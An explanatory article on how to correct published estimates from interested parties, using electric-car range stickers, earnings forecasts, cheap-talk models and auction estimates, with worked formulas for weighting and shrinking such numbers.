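# Discounting reference numbers published by interested parties

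## What a number from an interested party can tell a reader

A reference number is a published estimate, forecast, range or score that other people use as a starting point for their own reasoning. Auction houses estimate prices before a sale, companies forecast their earnings, government agencies project budgets, and AI developers report their models' test scores. Each of these publishers gains or loses by how readers receive the number, so a reader has to work out how far it probably lies from the truth, and how much to rely on it after allowing for that. The task is the same for a person comparing cars and for a reasoning system built on a language model. Much of the method comes from statisticians who had to combine medical or social studies of uneven quality.

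For example, a carmaker sells more electric cars if buyers believe the cars go far on one charge. In Australia, a windscreen sticker on a new car gives the range that the carmaker reported from a laboratory test. The sticker for the BYD Atto 3 Essential, a medium-sized SUV, gave 410 km. The Australian Automobile Association, the national motoring body, drove the car around a 93 km circuit near Geelong and got a range of 328 km, 20% less, according to RACV's *Does your electric car match its driving range claim?* (2026). None of the 20 electric cars the association has tested so far has matched its sticker. The shortfalls run from 3% to 31%, according to EV Central's *Tesla Model Y triumphs again in latest AAA real-world EV range tests*.

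The choice of laboratory test accounts for 65 km of the Atto 3's 82 km gap. Australian rules let a carmaker report range from either an older, more lenient test (NEDC) or a newer, stricter one (WLTP). The 410 km figure comes from the older test. The same car gets 345 km on the newer one, and Thai (2026) points out in *Tesla Model Y Hits Record Real-World Range but Still Falls Short* that the road result is only 5%, or 17 km, below that. Thai thinks the 410 km is simply the figure BYD submitted when it launched the model.

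### Four sources of error

The association drove one reference car over its route 23 times while developing the test, and the car's fuel consumption varied by less than 2.5%. The road results have other weaknesses: carsales mentions weather, traffic and the use of second-hand cars, and the testers extrapolate from the circuit instead of driving until the battery is empty. But noise, meaning error with no steady direction, should push some cars above their stickers and others below. If each car were as likely to beat its sticker as to miss it, the chance of 20 misses in a row would be about one in a million.

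Honest optimism is a consistent error in one direction that would remain even if the publisher had nothing to gain. A builder who forgets about bad weather will underestimate how long a job takes, even with nothing to gain from a short estimate. Some of the error in the stickers is probably of this kind, since the carmakers did not devise the mandatory laboratory tests, as carsales notes in their defence. Many conventional cars in the same programme also did worse than their official figures. Of the 163 petrol, diesel and hybrid vehicles, 76% used more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, though one Subaru hybrid used 12% less.

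Shading is the part of a reference number's error that comes from the publisher's interest in how readers receive it. A carmaker shades its range figure if it picks the more lenient test to get a bigger number, or if it tunes the car for the laboratory. According to RACQ's *Not all EVs get home on their lab range*, the Australian road-test programme began in response to the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, which showed that tighter rules give carmakers a reason to optimise for the laboratory. Economists have models that predict the amount of shading from what a publisher stands to gain and what it would lose by publishing a false number. It is hard to say whether the 410 km figure is shaded, because a company that left an old filing in place through inattention would publish the same number as one that left it there because it looked good.

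Selection bias arises because readers see only some of the cases or results, and it can occur even if every number is honest. Suppose ten forecasters estimate the same quantity, with no bias and a typical error of 10 each, and a newspaper prints only the highest estimate. On average, the printed number will be about 15 too high. A car buyer who shortlists the models with the longest stated range introduces a similar bias herself, because some of those models made the list through a lucky or generous test. Researchers face the same problem when they predict an effect from published studies, and *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation* (Ganong, Garg and Kasy, 2026) includes a correction for it in its toolkit for economists.

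A single bad forecast seldom reveals why it was wrong. Before the 2026 football World Cup, a study forecast about $160 million in extra hotel revenue for Los Angeles. Afterwards, a research manager at the consultancy Beacon Economics put the gain closer to $100 million, while New York and New Jersey did better than expected, according to Columbia Gorge News (2026). The Los Angeles result alone could not show whether the forecasters had been unlucky, too optimistic or willing to tell an interested party what it wanted to hear.

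For most purposes the reader doesn't need to know why a published number is too high. A driver who sets out on a 340 km trip in the Atto 3 is likely to run out of charge whether the 410 came from deceit, old paperwork or a gentle test. It would help her to know the usual size of the overstatement and how much it varies from car to car. The four BYD cars whose results RACV lists fell short of their stickers by 19% to 24%, and the three Tesla Model Ys by 3% to 8%. BYD's stickers are much further off, but they are about equally predictable. Reducing the Atto 3's 410 km by the average shortfall of the other three BYD cars gives about 320 km, within 8 km of what the testers found. The same method, applied to the newest Model Y using the other two Teslas, also comes within 8 km. These are tiny samples, and the closeness of the match is partly luck. Still, a buyer with this record could use either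 company's sticker without having an opinion about either company's honesty. Motive becomes useful when the reader has to predict an error that nobody has measured yet, for instance because the publisher's incentives have changed.

### The basic calculation

The reader begins with a prior estimate, meaning what she would estimate, and how uncertainly, without the reference number. Call the estimate m and its variance T. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical miss.) The reference number r is the truth plus shading plus noise, and the noise has variance S. The reader expects shading of b on average, and W is the variance that expresses how unsure she is about it. Her corrected estimate is then

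corrected estimate = m + w(r − b − m), where w = T / (T + S + W)

r − b is the reference number with the expected shading removed. Subtracting m, her earlier estimate, leaves the surprise. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of that surprise she should accept. It is large when she knows little herself (large T) and small when the number is noisy (large S) or the publisher's shading is hard to predict (large W). The discount consists of both removing the expected shading and giving the number less weight. If she also expects honest optimism or selection, she includes their average in b and her uncertainty about them in W, because the calculation is the same whatever the source of the bias.

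Suppose a reader would guess 80, with a standard deviation of 20, and then sees a published figure of 120. She expects it to be shaded upward by 15. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and so does her uncertainty about the shading. The variances are 400, 100 and 100, so w is 400/600, or 0.67. The cleaned number is 105, which is 25 above her prior estimate. She moves up by two thirds of that difference, to about 97.

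The same answer comes out of a weighted average of 80 and 105 in which each figure counts in inverse proportion to its variance. The variance of the cleaned number is 200, half that of her own guess, so it counts twice as much. Other assumptions about the shading lead to quite different estimates from the same 120:

| What the reader assumes | Weight w | Estimate | Standard deviation she would state |
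|---|---|---|---|
| The number is worthless | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| There is no shading | 0.80 | 112 | 8.9 |
| Shading is exactly 15 | 0.80 | 100 | 8.9 |
| Shading is about 15, give or take 10 | 0.67 | 97 | 11.5 |
| Shading is about 15, give or take 40 | 0.19 | 85 | 18.0 |

The reader who ignores shading ends at 112, and the reader who ignores the number stays at 80. Ignoring the number is the worse mistake here, though it may seem safer. If shading averages 15, give or take 10, the typical error over many such cases is about 17 for the reader who trusts the number, 20 for the one who ignores it, and 11.5 for the one who corrects it. Ignoring the number would be better than trusting it only if average shading exceeded 20. The trusting reader's bigger problem is that she believes her typical error is 8.9, about half its actual size.

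The calculation does not depend on the assumption that interested parties publish bad numbers. If past results suggest that b and W are both close to zero, the correction for the publisher's interest should also be close to zero, and a reader who subtracts 15 out of general suspicion adds an error.

### Known and uncertain shading

A reader who knows the size of the shading loses no information. In the table, the reader who knows that the shading is exactly 15 ends up as certain as she would be with an unshaded number. The same would be true if the publisher had added 50 and everybody knew it, because she would subtract the 50.

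When readers don't know how much a number has been shaded, they can't simply subtract the shading, and the added uncertainty means they should give the number less weight. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) makes this distinction for medical studies. A bias of known size only shifts an estimate, whereas a bias of unknown size also widens the range around it. The paper reanalyses eight comparative studies of a preventive treatment for Rhesus-negative pregnant women, only one of them a randomised trial, using expert opinion to estimate the likely size of each study's biases and the uncertainty about that size. Adjusting for these biases moved the combined estimate by only about 10%, towards a larger effect, but almost tripled its variance.

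At the far end of this scale, the number becomes useless. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) considers a researcher with one small experiment and many observational studies, which may be biased because nobody assigned their groups at random. If she has no idea of the size or direction of that bias, she should give the observational studies zero weight, however many she collects, a result that goes back to Gerber, Green and Kaplan (2004). In the formula above, this is the limit as W grows without bound. Trying to estimate the average bias from the same observational studies does not help. Wu and colleagues show that her estimate stays where the experiment put it, while her stated uncertainty shrinks without justification.

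Their remedy is to look at cases where the truth is already known. If a treatment has no effect and a study of it finds one, the finding is bias (plus noise), and with enough such cases a researcher can estimate both the average bias and its spread. The researcher then subtracts the average and adds the spread to the noise, as with b and W. Wu and colleagues tried this on a large field experiment about household water use in Atlanta. They kept a small part of the data as the experiment, built artificially biased studies from the rest, and treated the full experiment's result of −0.48 as the truth. The small experiment alone gave −1.40, with a 95% interval from −4.89 to 2.08. Adding the biased studies without any outside check on their average bias left the estimate at −1.40 and shrank the interval to between −1.84 and −0.97, which excludes −0.48. With the known cases added, the estimate was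 −0.58 and the interval ran from −0.90 to −0.27. For a reader of reference numbers, the equivalent of these known cases is the publisher's past numbers, paired with what later happened.

The formula assumes that the shading does not grow with the quantity itself. The car stickers break this assumption, because a 20% overstatement is 60 km on a short-range car and 120 km on a long-range one. Turner and colleagues treat such proportional biases separately from additive ones, and the simplest fix for a reader is to work in percentages or logarithms. The formula also uses only averages and variances, so it does not need bell-shaped distributions. But it can be a crude guide to a publisher who is either perfectly honest or off by 40, and in that case it is worth finding out which.

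### Using a number and being anchored by it

Anchoring is the pull of a stated number on an estimate beyond what the number's information justifies. Suppose a reader estimates 80, then sees a published figure of 120. Given her beliefs about the noise and shading in that figure, its information justifies raising her estimate to 97. If she raised it to 105 with the same beliefs, the last 8 would be anchoring. If the 120 had come from a random-number generator, any change it caused in her estimate would be anchoring.

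This makes anchoring hard to diagnose from movement alone. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that a language model ignored stated numbers on facts it knew and nearly repeated them for invented quantities. Bose considers the near-repetition arguably rational, since the model had nothing else to go on (T is enormous, so w is close to 1). *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) avoids this problem by presenting the same number once as random output and once as coming from a reliable source.

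The formula needs a prior estimate made without the reference number, but readers often see that number first. If seeing the 120 has already raised a reader's own guess from 80 to 95, the calculation counts the 120 twice and gives about 102 instead of 97.

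## Predicting the shading from the publisher's incentives

A reader who has no record of a publisher's past errors can use its incentives to estimate the average shading and how unsure she should be about it. Incentives are usually a better guide to the direction of the shading than to its size. Before she looks at any data, she can ask:

- Who acts on the number?
- Which way does the publisher want those people to move?
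- What would the publisher lose if somebody caught an error?
- When could anybody check the number?
- Could the publisher have stayed silent?

While an estate agent is competing for an owner's business, the owner acts on the agent's valuation of the house, and a high one may win the contract. Once the agent has the contract, buyers act on the number, and a low one may attract more of them, so the expected shading changes from upward to downward. The sale will show how far off the number was, but only after the owner has signed, and the agent can always blame the market. Owners ask for a valuation, so the agent could hardly decline to give one, and a reader learns nothing from the fact that a number exists.

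### Shading can go down as well as up

An auction house may set a low estimate to attract bidders, and a company may forecast low earnings so that it can beat the forecast. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) found shading in both directions among companies' own earnings forecasts. Where investors had trouble detecting bias, financially distressed firms were more optimistic than healthy ones, and firms in concentrated industries were more pessimistic than firms with more competitors. The pessimistic firms may have wanted to discourage new rivals.

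One publisher can shade the same quantity down in private and up in public. *Expectations Management* (Versano and Trueman, 2013) models a firm whose earnings depend on its underlying quality and on passing market conditions. Investors learn about market conditions from an analyst's forecast. If the firm earns a lot after the analyst forecast a bad year, investors conclude that the firm is good, and the share price rises. The manager therefore has a reason to guide the analyst downwards in private. The manager also shades the public forecast upwards, so that investors will underestimate how far the private guidance lowered the analyst's forecast. Versano and Trueman suggest that Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that restricts private communication between managers and analysts, may have reduced both kinds of shading. The incentive to guide the analyst downwards depends on fairly accurate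 accounts. If reported earnings are noisy enough, investors use the analyst's forecast as evidence about the earnings themselves, and a low forecast then lowers the price.

### When honesty pays an auctioneer

Sometimes the incentives predict no shading at all. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) compared ways a seller could handle private information about an object, such as an expert's appraisal of a painting. The seller could hide it, publish all of it, publish only good news, give a rough summary or add random noise. Publishing everything gave the highest expected price in all three types of auction they examined, and they concluded that "Honesty is the best policy". Economists call the underlying result the linkage principle.

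The reasoning is easiest to follow in an auction for a painting where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder has her own estimate of the painting's worth, and a high estimate by one makes high estimates by the others more likely. Bidders have to be cautious because the winner tends to be the one who overestimated most (the "winner's curse"). In the equilibrium that Milgrom and Weber describe, each bids what the painting would be worth if the highest rival estimate equalled her own. The runner-up's bid sets the price, but the winner's estimate was higher than the runner-up's, so the painting is probably worth more than the runner-up assumed. An honest appraisal tends to be high in those cases, and a runner-up who sees it beforehand bids more.

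The gain is an average over many sales. A bad appraisal still lowers the price of the painting it describes, so the seller has to commit to publishing before seeing the appraisal. Milgrom and Weber also assume that bidders believe the seller, which they suggest might hold if buyers had some recourse against false statements or if the seller were an auction house that valued its reputation. When there is a reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept), good news draws in extra bidders and bad news drives some away, but the result still holds if the seller adjusts the reserve so that the same bidders take part either way. All of this is a reason to expect little shading in the appraisals of a house that sells every week to the same dealers, but a much weaker reason to trust somebody selling one inherited painting.

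### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call claims "cheap talk" when they can be made freely, whether true or false, and nobody can verify them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a biased publisher can still convey information through such claims, but only by indicating a range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof without changing the theorem.

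Suppose an adviser knows the right size for a project on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reader considers every value equally likely. The reader wants to choose the right size, but the adviser wants her to choose a size 0.1 larger. The adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure, because if the reader believed it, the adviser would add 0.1, and if she subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the adviser would add 0.2.

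Two messages, "small" and "large", can work. Let s be the value at which the adviser switches from one to the other. A reader who hears "small" picks the middle of the lower range, s/2, and one who hears "large" picks the middle of the upper range, (1 + s)/2. An adviser whose true value is exactly s must be indifferent between the two messages, so the size it would like, s + 0.1, has to lie halfway between her two choices:

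s + 0.1 = ½ [s/2 + (1 + s)/2]

This gives s = 0.3. The reader chooses 0.15 or 0.65, and an adviser at the split, who would like 0.4, is 0.25 away from both. A third message will not fit, because the same condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2. With a bias of 0.01, seven messages would fit, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the reader learns nothing.

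The two crude messages still help, reducing the reader's typical error from 0.29 to 0.18. "Small" is more informative because it narrows the truth to a range 0.3 wide, while "large" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide. If the adviser writes "0.83" and has nothing to lose by doing so, the reader should take it to mean "large". The choice of words doesn't matter, and as Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk*, the adviser could use the names of football teams. There is always another equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and the reader ignores the message.

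### Claims that cost something

Most published numbers fall between these extremes, because misstating a figure has drawbacks for the publisher: a fine, the effort of falsifying the accounts, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008), these drawbacks grow with the size of the misstatement, and almost every publisher exaggerates. The reader expects this and corrects for it, so a publisher that told the truth would lose out, because the reader would apply the same correction and arrive at too low a figure.

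Suppose again that the adviser has a bias of 0.1, and that misstating the size by some amount hurts the adviser as much as the reader missing the adviser's preferred size by that amount. Except near the bottom of the scale, Kartik's equations then put each report about 0.1 above the truth. An adviser whose true value is 0.5 reports 0.6, and the reader subtracts 0.1 to recover the truth. If lying hurt half as much, the exaggeration would be about 0.2, and she could subtract that too. Near the top of the scale, though, the adviser runs out of room to exaggerate. Every adviser whose true value is above about 0.86 reports 1, so the reader can't tell them apart. A reader of customer ratings, exam grades or anything else with a maximum should therefore expect the highest numbers to be the least informative.

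If the scale has no maximum, the publisher can keep exaggerating and the reader can keep correcting. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that this can happen even if lying carries no penalty, provided that some readers believe what they read. Suppose a stock is worth $100 and an analyst wants investors to value it, on average, at $110. If half of them are credulous, the analyst publishes $120. The credulous investors value the stock at $120, the others work out the true $100, and the average is $110. If only one investor in ten is credulous, the analyst has to publish $200 for the same average. The exaggeration equals the bias (here $10) divided by the credulous share, so it grows as credulous readers become rarer.

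The $200 figure is hard to take literally, since an analyst who published it would soon face other consequences. But the reasoning shows why a sophisticated reader has to consider the rest of the audience. It also applies to readers who discount every number a little by rule of thumb. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, the publisher inflates the number further to offset the discount, and those readers' estimates are still too high.

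Penalties for misreporting protect the reader only if somebody checks the report against the truth. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies publishers who are penalized for departing from a private figure, such as the output of a bank's own valuation model or an auditor's internal score, whether or not that figure is right. Stricter enforcement can then make reports less informative, because they follow the internal model's errors more closely. The publisher may also have chosen the model's inputs beforehand. The range sticker on the BYD Atto 3 has a similar problem, since 410 km was a correct report of a lenient laboratory test. Before relying on penalties to keep a publisher honest, a reader should find out what an inspector would compare the number with.

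### Uncertain motives

The reader in these examples knows what the publisher wants, so she can often undo the shading completely. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) model a reader who does not know what the publisher wants. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out the derivation for a manager who reports earnings to investors.

The firm's true value has variance V around what investors expect. The manager observes it with noise of variance N, then adds shading of amount d and reports the total. Each unit rise in the share price is worth x to the manager, where x is positive for someone who wants a high price and negative for someone who wants a low one. Only the manager knows x, which has variance X to investors. Shading costs the manager cd²/2, so a larger c makes the cost climb faster. The price rises by B for each extra unit of reported earnings, so B is the weight investors give the report.

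One more unit of shading raises the price by B, which is worth Bx to the manager, and it costs cd. The manager stops where the two are equal, at d = Bx/c. Because investors don't know x, the shading has a variance of B²X/c² in their eyes. They weight the report by the share of its total variance that comes from the firm's true value:

B = V / (V + N + B²X/c²)

This is the weight w from the basic calculation, with V for the variance of the prior estimate, N for the noise, and B²X/c² for the uncertainty about shading. Unlike in that calculation, B appears on both sides of the equation, because the manager's reward for shading depends on how much investors rely on the report.

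Let V = 1, N = 0 and X/c² = 1. If investors gave the report full weight, the shading would have a variance of 1, equal to that of the firm's value, and they should reduce the weight to 0.5. At that weight the manager gains less from shading, so its variance falls to 0.25 and the right weight becomes 0.8. The weight B is consistent with the shading that results from it when B³ + B = 1, which gives a weight of about 0.68. The report then removes 68% of the variance in investors' beliefs about the firm. If investors knew the manager's motive exactly, the report would remove all of the variance, however strong the motive. The consistent weight is 0.92 when X/c² is 0.1, and 0.39 when it is 10.

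Investors also subtract the average shading, which is B times the average of x, divided by c. When they become less sure of the motive, B falls, and so does the average shading. A reader who can't tell what a publisher wants should therefore subtract less than she would if she were sure of an equally strong motive, and give the adjusted number less weight.

Shading does not necessarily benefit the manager. In Nguyen's version of the algebra, the option to shade helps the manager on average only if the variance of x is greater than the square of its mean, which requires investors to be quite unsure which way the manager is pushing. If the manager's motive is obvious, investors subtract the shading and the manager still bears its cost.

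### Shading that everyone expects

That manager would be better off if shading were impossible, but will shade anyway. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) explains why with a signal-jamming model. Managers in the model can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting spending on client service or charging prices that will drive customers away. Investors can't see how much a firm does this, but they know it happens and subtract the amount they expect. If a manager refrains, investors still subtract that amount and undervalue the firm. So managers keep sacrificing good investments to raise reported earnings, even though investors aren't misled. Stein compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

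The sacrifice can be large. In Stein's model the manager keeps borrowing from the future until the last dollar of current earnings costs

(1 + i)/(1 − f) × (1 + fa/i)

dollars of next year's earnings. Here i is the discount rate, f is the fraction of the manager's shares to be sold at the current price, and a is the weight that investors give to the latest earnings when they forecast later ones. With a discount rate of 10%, a tenth of the shares for sale and a weight of one half, the manager gives up $1.83 next year for a dollar now. A manager who cared only about the firm's long-run value would stop at $1.10.

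The pressure depends on a, so it is weakest where current earnings matter little to investors. Stein thinks this may be why young technology companies can invest heavily and report losses without the market punishing them. A reference number may therefore become more shaded once people start to rely on it, and an old track record can make it look better than it now is. A reader should also subtract the usual shading from a number that shows no sign of manipulation, unless she has evidence that its publisher is an exception.

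Some firms may well have no reason to shade their earnings. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models firms whose value has fallen for reasons that may or may not last. In the model, managers who know the trouble is temporary cut investment to boost earnings and show investors that the firm is sound, but firms with strong fundamentals don't need to. If that is right, a reader who subtracts the same amount from every firm's earnings will undervalue some of the strongest.

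### What a missing number means

Readers may learn something when a publisher could have given a number and did not. Kartik traces the standard argument to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose a product has a test score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and the manufacturer can publish the true score or nothing, but cannot lie. If manufacturers with scores below 60 stay silent, buyers will put a silent manufacturer's score at 30 on average, so those between 30 and 60 would do better to publish. The average of the silent group then falls to 15, and those between 15 and 30 publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst product has no published score. Milgrom and Weber similarly argue that if a seller publishes only good appraisals, bidders who know the policy will treat silence as a bad sign.

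The argument holds only under several conditions, and a reader who forgets them will judge silent publishers too harshly. One condition is that publishing is free. If it costs the equivalent of 10 points, manufacturers with scores below 20 stay silent, and buyers should assume that a silent manufacturer's score is about 10 instead of 0.

Buyers also have to know that the score exists. If half of all manufacturers never ran the test, and buyers can't tell which, a missing score is only mildly bad news. Manufacturers that ran the test publish any score above about 41, and buyers should also estimate about 41 for a product with no published score, compared with 50 for a product they know nothing about. More scores can go unpublished if some buyers don't notice that one is missing, because a manufacturer with a poor score then gains more by leaving it out.

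Unravelling also requires that every manufacturer wants buyers to believe its score is high, that buyers know this, and that published scores are verifiable. If lying has almost no downside and every manufacturer wants to look as good as possible, Kartik's model has an equilibrium in which they all claim the maximum and buyers learn nothing from the claims. Silence can also have a legitimate reason. In Versano and Trueman's model, the manager prefers not to issue a public forecast because staying silent is a commitment not to steer the analyst in private.

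Missing scores also create a selection bias in the average of the rest. A reader can correct for it only if she has some idea how many scores there should have been.

The table lists the main incentives with the shading to expect from each. Real publishers often face more than one of them.

| Publisher's incentive | Expected sign | Likely form | How a reader could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent seller with a reputation to protect | Near zero | Full appraisals, including bad ones | Fairly easily, from later sales and the share of bad appraisals |
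| Wants to attract bidders or beat its own forecast | Down | Low estimate or cautious guidance | Outcomes land above the number too often |
| Wants a strong response, with no cost of lying and no check | Towards its interest | Precise figures that mean only "low" or "high" | Hardly at all from one number |
| Wants a strong response, but lying is costly | Towards its interest, less so as the cost rises | Steady exaggeration, with bunching at the top of a limited scale | A stable gap in past errors, and too many top scores |
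| Some readers take numbers at face value | Towards its interest | Exaggeration large enough to move the average reader | A stable gap that experienced readers already subtract |
| Motive unknown to readers | Either; the average may be zero | Shading that varies from one publisher to the next | Widely spread past errors, or disclosure of pay and shareholdings |
| Readers expect shading and subtract it | Usually up | Real sacrifices that improve the current figure | Poorly from the figure itself; better from weak later results |
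| Can withhold bad results | Up, through selection | Honest numbers with gaps | Only if the reader knows which numbers should exist |

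## Measuring past errors: the case of auction estimates

A reader who can compare a publisher's past numbers with what later happened can measure the usual error and correct for it, instead of inferring from incentives how much the publisher shades its numbers. Art auctions are a good example because the big houses publish an estimate for almost every lot, and the sale soon reveals a price. Auctions also show several ways a track record can mislead.

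### What the estimate predicts

Before a sale, an auction house publishes a low and a high estimate for each lot. The seller and the house also agree on a secret reserve price, which by convention does not exceed the low estimate. Mei and Moses (2002), in *Are Investors Credulous?*, put the typical reserve at 50% to 70% of the low estimate, though other researchers put it higher. The last bid is the hammer price. As the economists Ashenfelter and Graddy explain, the hammer also falls on unsold lots. If the bidding stops below the reserve, the lot goes back to its owner, and the trade calls it "bought in".

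The buyer pays more than the hammer price, because the house adds a commission called the buyer's premium. In 2002 the main New York houses charged 19.5% of the first $100,000 and 10% of the rest, so a painting with a hammer price of $100,000 cost its buyer $119,500. If the midpoint of the estimate was also $100,000, the house had predicted the hammer price exactly, but a reader who compared the estimate with the amount paid would think it was $19,500 too low.

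Estimates refer to the hammer price, so the reader has to subtract the buyer's premium from a sale price before comparing it with the estimate. This can take some work, because sales databases sometimes mix prices that include the premium with prices that don't. Headline figures need the same check. Masterworks' *How auction estimates are set and how often they're wrong* cites a Merrill report that 53% of lots at the three major houses sold above their estimates in 2025. The reader can't use that figure to correct an estimate without knowing whether the prices include the premium.

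Auction houses set the width of the estimate range mostly by convention, so it is a poor measure of their confidence. *Biased Auctioneers* (Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues, 2023) looked at 177 lots that Christie's offered in the United States with a low estimate of $100,000, and 175 of them had a high estimate of $150,000. Readers have to work out how uncertain an estimate is from past results.

### Fitting a line to the record

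Most researchers take the midpoint of the range as the auction house's estimate. Bauwens and Ginsburgh (2000), in *Art experts and auctions*, tried other weightings of the low and high figures for 1,621 silver teapots and coffee pots, but the fit hardly improved.

The next step is to take logarithms, so that a 10% error counts the same on a cheap print as on a Picasso. Otherwise a few expensive lots would dominate the result. In Aubry and colleagues' data, the average hammer price is $61,225, but the median is $3,271.

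The reader then fits a straight line to the past lots:

ln(P/C) = α + β ln(E/C)

P is the hammer price, E is the estimate and C is a typical estimate, say $10,000. The intercept α is the average error, in logarithms, on a lot estimated at C. The slope β shows whether the error changes with the size of the estimate. If α is 0 and β is 1, the estimates need no correction on average. If β is 1 and α is not 0, every lot needs the same percentage correction.

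Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.95. A lot estimated at $10,000 will typically sell for about 11% more than its estimate, and one estimated at $1 million for about 12% less. Lots estimated at about $74,000 will typically sell for their estimates. A researcher who studied ordinary lots at this house could therefore correctly report that its estimates are too low, while another who studied masterpieces could correctly report that they are too high.

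Researchers often leave out C, which makes the intercept easy to misread. Gurjar and Ananthakumar (2022), in *Auctions and Estimates*, fitted such a line to sales of Indian paintings and got an intercept of 0.870 and a slope of 0.947. They read the intercept as an underestimate of 138%, but that figure applies only to a painting estimated at one dollar. Leaving aside their adjustment for unsold lots, the same line gives an underestimate of about 46% at $10,000 and about 15% at $1 million.

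For a reader who knows nothing about a painting except its estimate, the slope β serves as the weight w in the basic calculation, so random errors in the estimates will pull β below 1 even if the house is honest. The fitted line therefore already discounts the estimate for noise, and a reader who has applied it should not do so again.

Lots in the same sale share the same market, so a hundred results from one boom year are much less useful than a hundred spread over ten years. In Gurjar and Ananthakumar's fuller model, a painting auctioned in 2006 sold for about 2.6 times as much as one with the same estimate and characteristics in 2000. That difference seems to reflect a market that rose faster than expected, and it would be a mistake to build it into a permanent correction. Ashenfelter and Graddy found in *Sale Rates and Price Movements in Art Auctions* that the share of lots sold also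 rises when prices unexpectedly go up, so an unusually high sale rate is a sign that estimates from that period will look too low.

### Short records

A small auction house may have only a handful of past results, and their average could easily be a fluke. The usual remedy is to pull that average towards the average for similar houses:

expected error = μ + k(y − μ), where k = n / (n + s²/τ²)

Here y is the house's own average error over n lots, measured as ln(P/E), so it is positive when estimates are too low, and μ is the average across similar houses. Within a house, s² is the variance of errors between lots, while τ² is the variance of true average errors between houses. The weight k rises from near 0 to near 1 as the house's record gets longer.

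Suppose errors vary from lot to lot with a standard deviation of 0.40, and true averages vary between houses with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then s²/τ² is 16. Similar houses average 0.05, but this one has averaged 0.30 over 8 lots. The weight is 8/24, so the reader should expect an error of about 0.13. If the house had averaged 0.30 over 80 lots, she should expect about 0.26. With only 2 lots, she should expect 0.08, close to the 0.05 she would assume for a house with no record.

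To estimate τ², she takes the variance of the houses' observed averages and subtracts the average of s²/n, which is the variance expected from chance alone. If the result is zero or negative, the houses don't detectably differ and she should use the same correction for all of them. Her remaining uncertainty about this house's true average has a variance of (1 − k)τ², which belongs in W, the uncertainty about shading in the basic calculation. In that calculation, b is the expected error with its sign reversed, since b is positive when the published number is too high.

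### Lots that fail to sell

Auction records have a selection problem, because an item has a selling price only if somebody bid enough. Suppose a house's estimates are honest and right on average. It estimates a large number of paintings at 100, the highest bids have a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.40 in logarithms, and every reserve is 75. About 24% of the paintings fail to sell. The rest sell for 17.5% more than the estimate on average (averaging in logarithms). A reader who sees only those sales will think the house deliberately sets its estimates low.

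She could count each unsold painting as if it had sold at its reserve. That reduces the apparent underestimate only to about 6%, because the bids that fell short averaged about 59. A better method is to treat each unsold lot as a bid somewhere below the reserve, and find the distribution of bids that best fits both the sales and the failures. Another common method, from the economist James Heckman, first predicts each lot's chance of selling, then adds a term based on that chance to the price regression to account for the difference between lots that sell and lots in general.

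In their study of silver auctions, Bauwens and Ginsburgh had no data on unsold lots, so they modelled the reserve prices that would have kept those lots from selling. For a piece estimated at £1,500, this adjustment reduced the apparent underestimate from 18% to about 6% at Christie's and from 21% to about 9% at Sotheby's. Sotheby's, unlike Christie's, overestimated pieces worth less than about £510.

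Not every reader should make this adjustment. A bidder who wants to know what she will pay if she wins should look only at lots that sold, and in the example above she should add 17.5% to the estimate. An owner who wants to know what a painting would bring needs to count the unsold lots as well, because the painting might not sell.

### Why the studies disagree

*Vested Interest and Biased Price Estimates* (Mei and Moses, 2005) found that estimates for expensive paintings were consistently too high over 30 years. Several earlier studies had found that estimates were too low. McAndrew, Smith and Thompson (2012) thought this apparent bias might come from leaving out unsold lots. They used the prices of French Impressionist paintings that sold to work out what the unsold ones would have fetched. The bias disappeared when they included the unsold paintings and returned when they left them out.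 *Are Art Auction Estimates Biased?* (Ekelund, Jackson and Tollison, 2013) then applied Heckman's method to works by eight American artists and still found that estimates were too low.

| Study | Lots | Treatment of unsold lots | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauwens and Ginsburgh | 1,621 pieces of English silver, 1976–1990 | Not in the data; modelled | Slightly too low, except for cheap pieces at Sotheby's |
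| Mei and Moses, 2002 version | 6,114 sales of paintings, 1973–2002 | Left out | Too high for expensive paintings |
| McAndrew, Smith and Thompson | 4,174 French Impressionist paintings, 1985–2001 | Prices imputed | No bias |
| Ekelund and colleagues | 557 American works, 1987–2008, of which 135 unsold | Heckman's method | Too low, more so for expensive works |
| Gurjar and Ananthakumar | 5,077 Indian paintings, 2000–2018, of which 1,938 unsold | Heckman's method | Too low up to about $14.4 million, too high above |

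Separating level from slope resolves some of the disagreement. Mei and Moses's result is mainly about the slope, which they put at 0.969. At that slope, the ratio of price to estimate is about 13% lower for a painting estimated at $1 million than for one estimated at $10,000. This can be true even if estimates are too low for most paintings. Leaving out unsold lots can't easily explain their result, because it usually makes estimates look too low.

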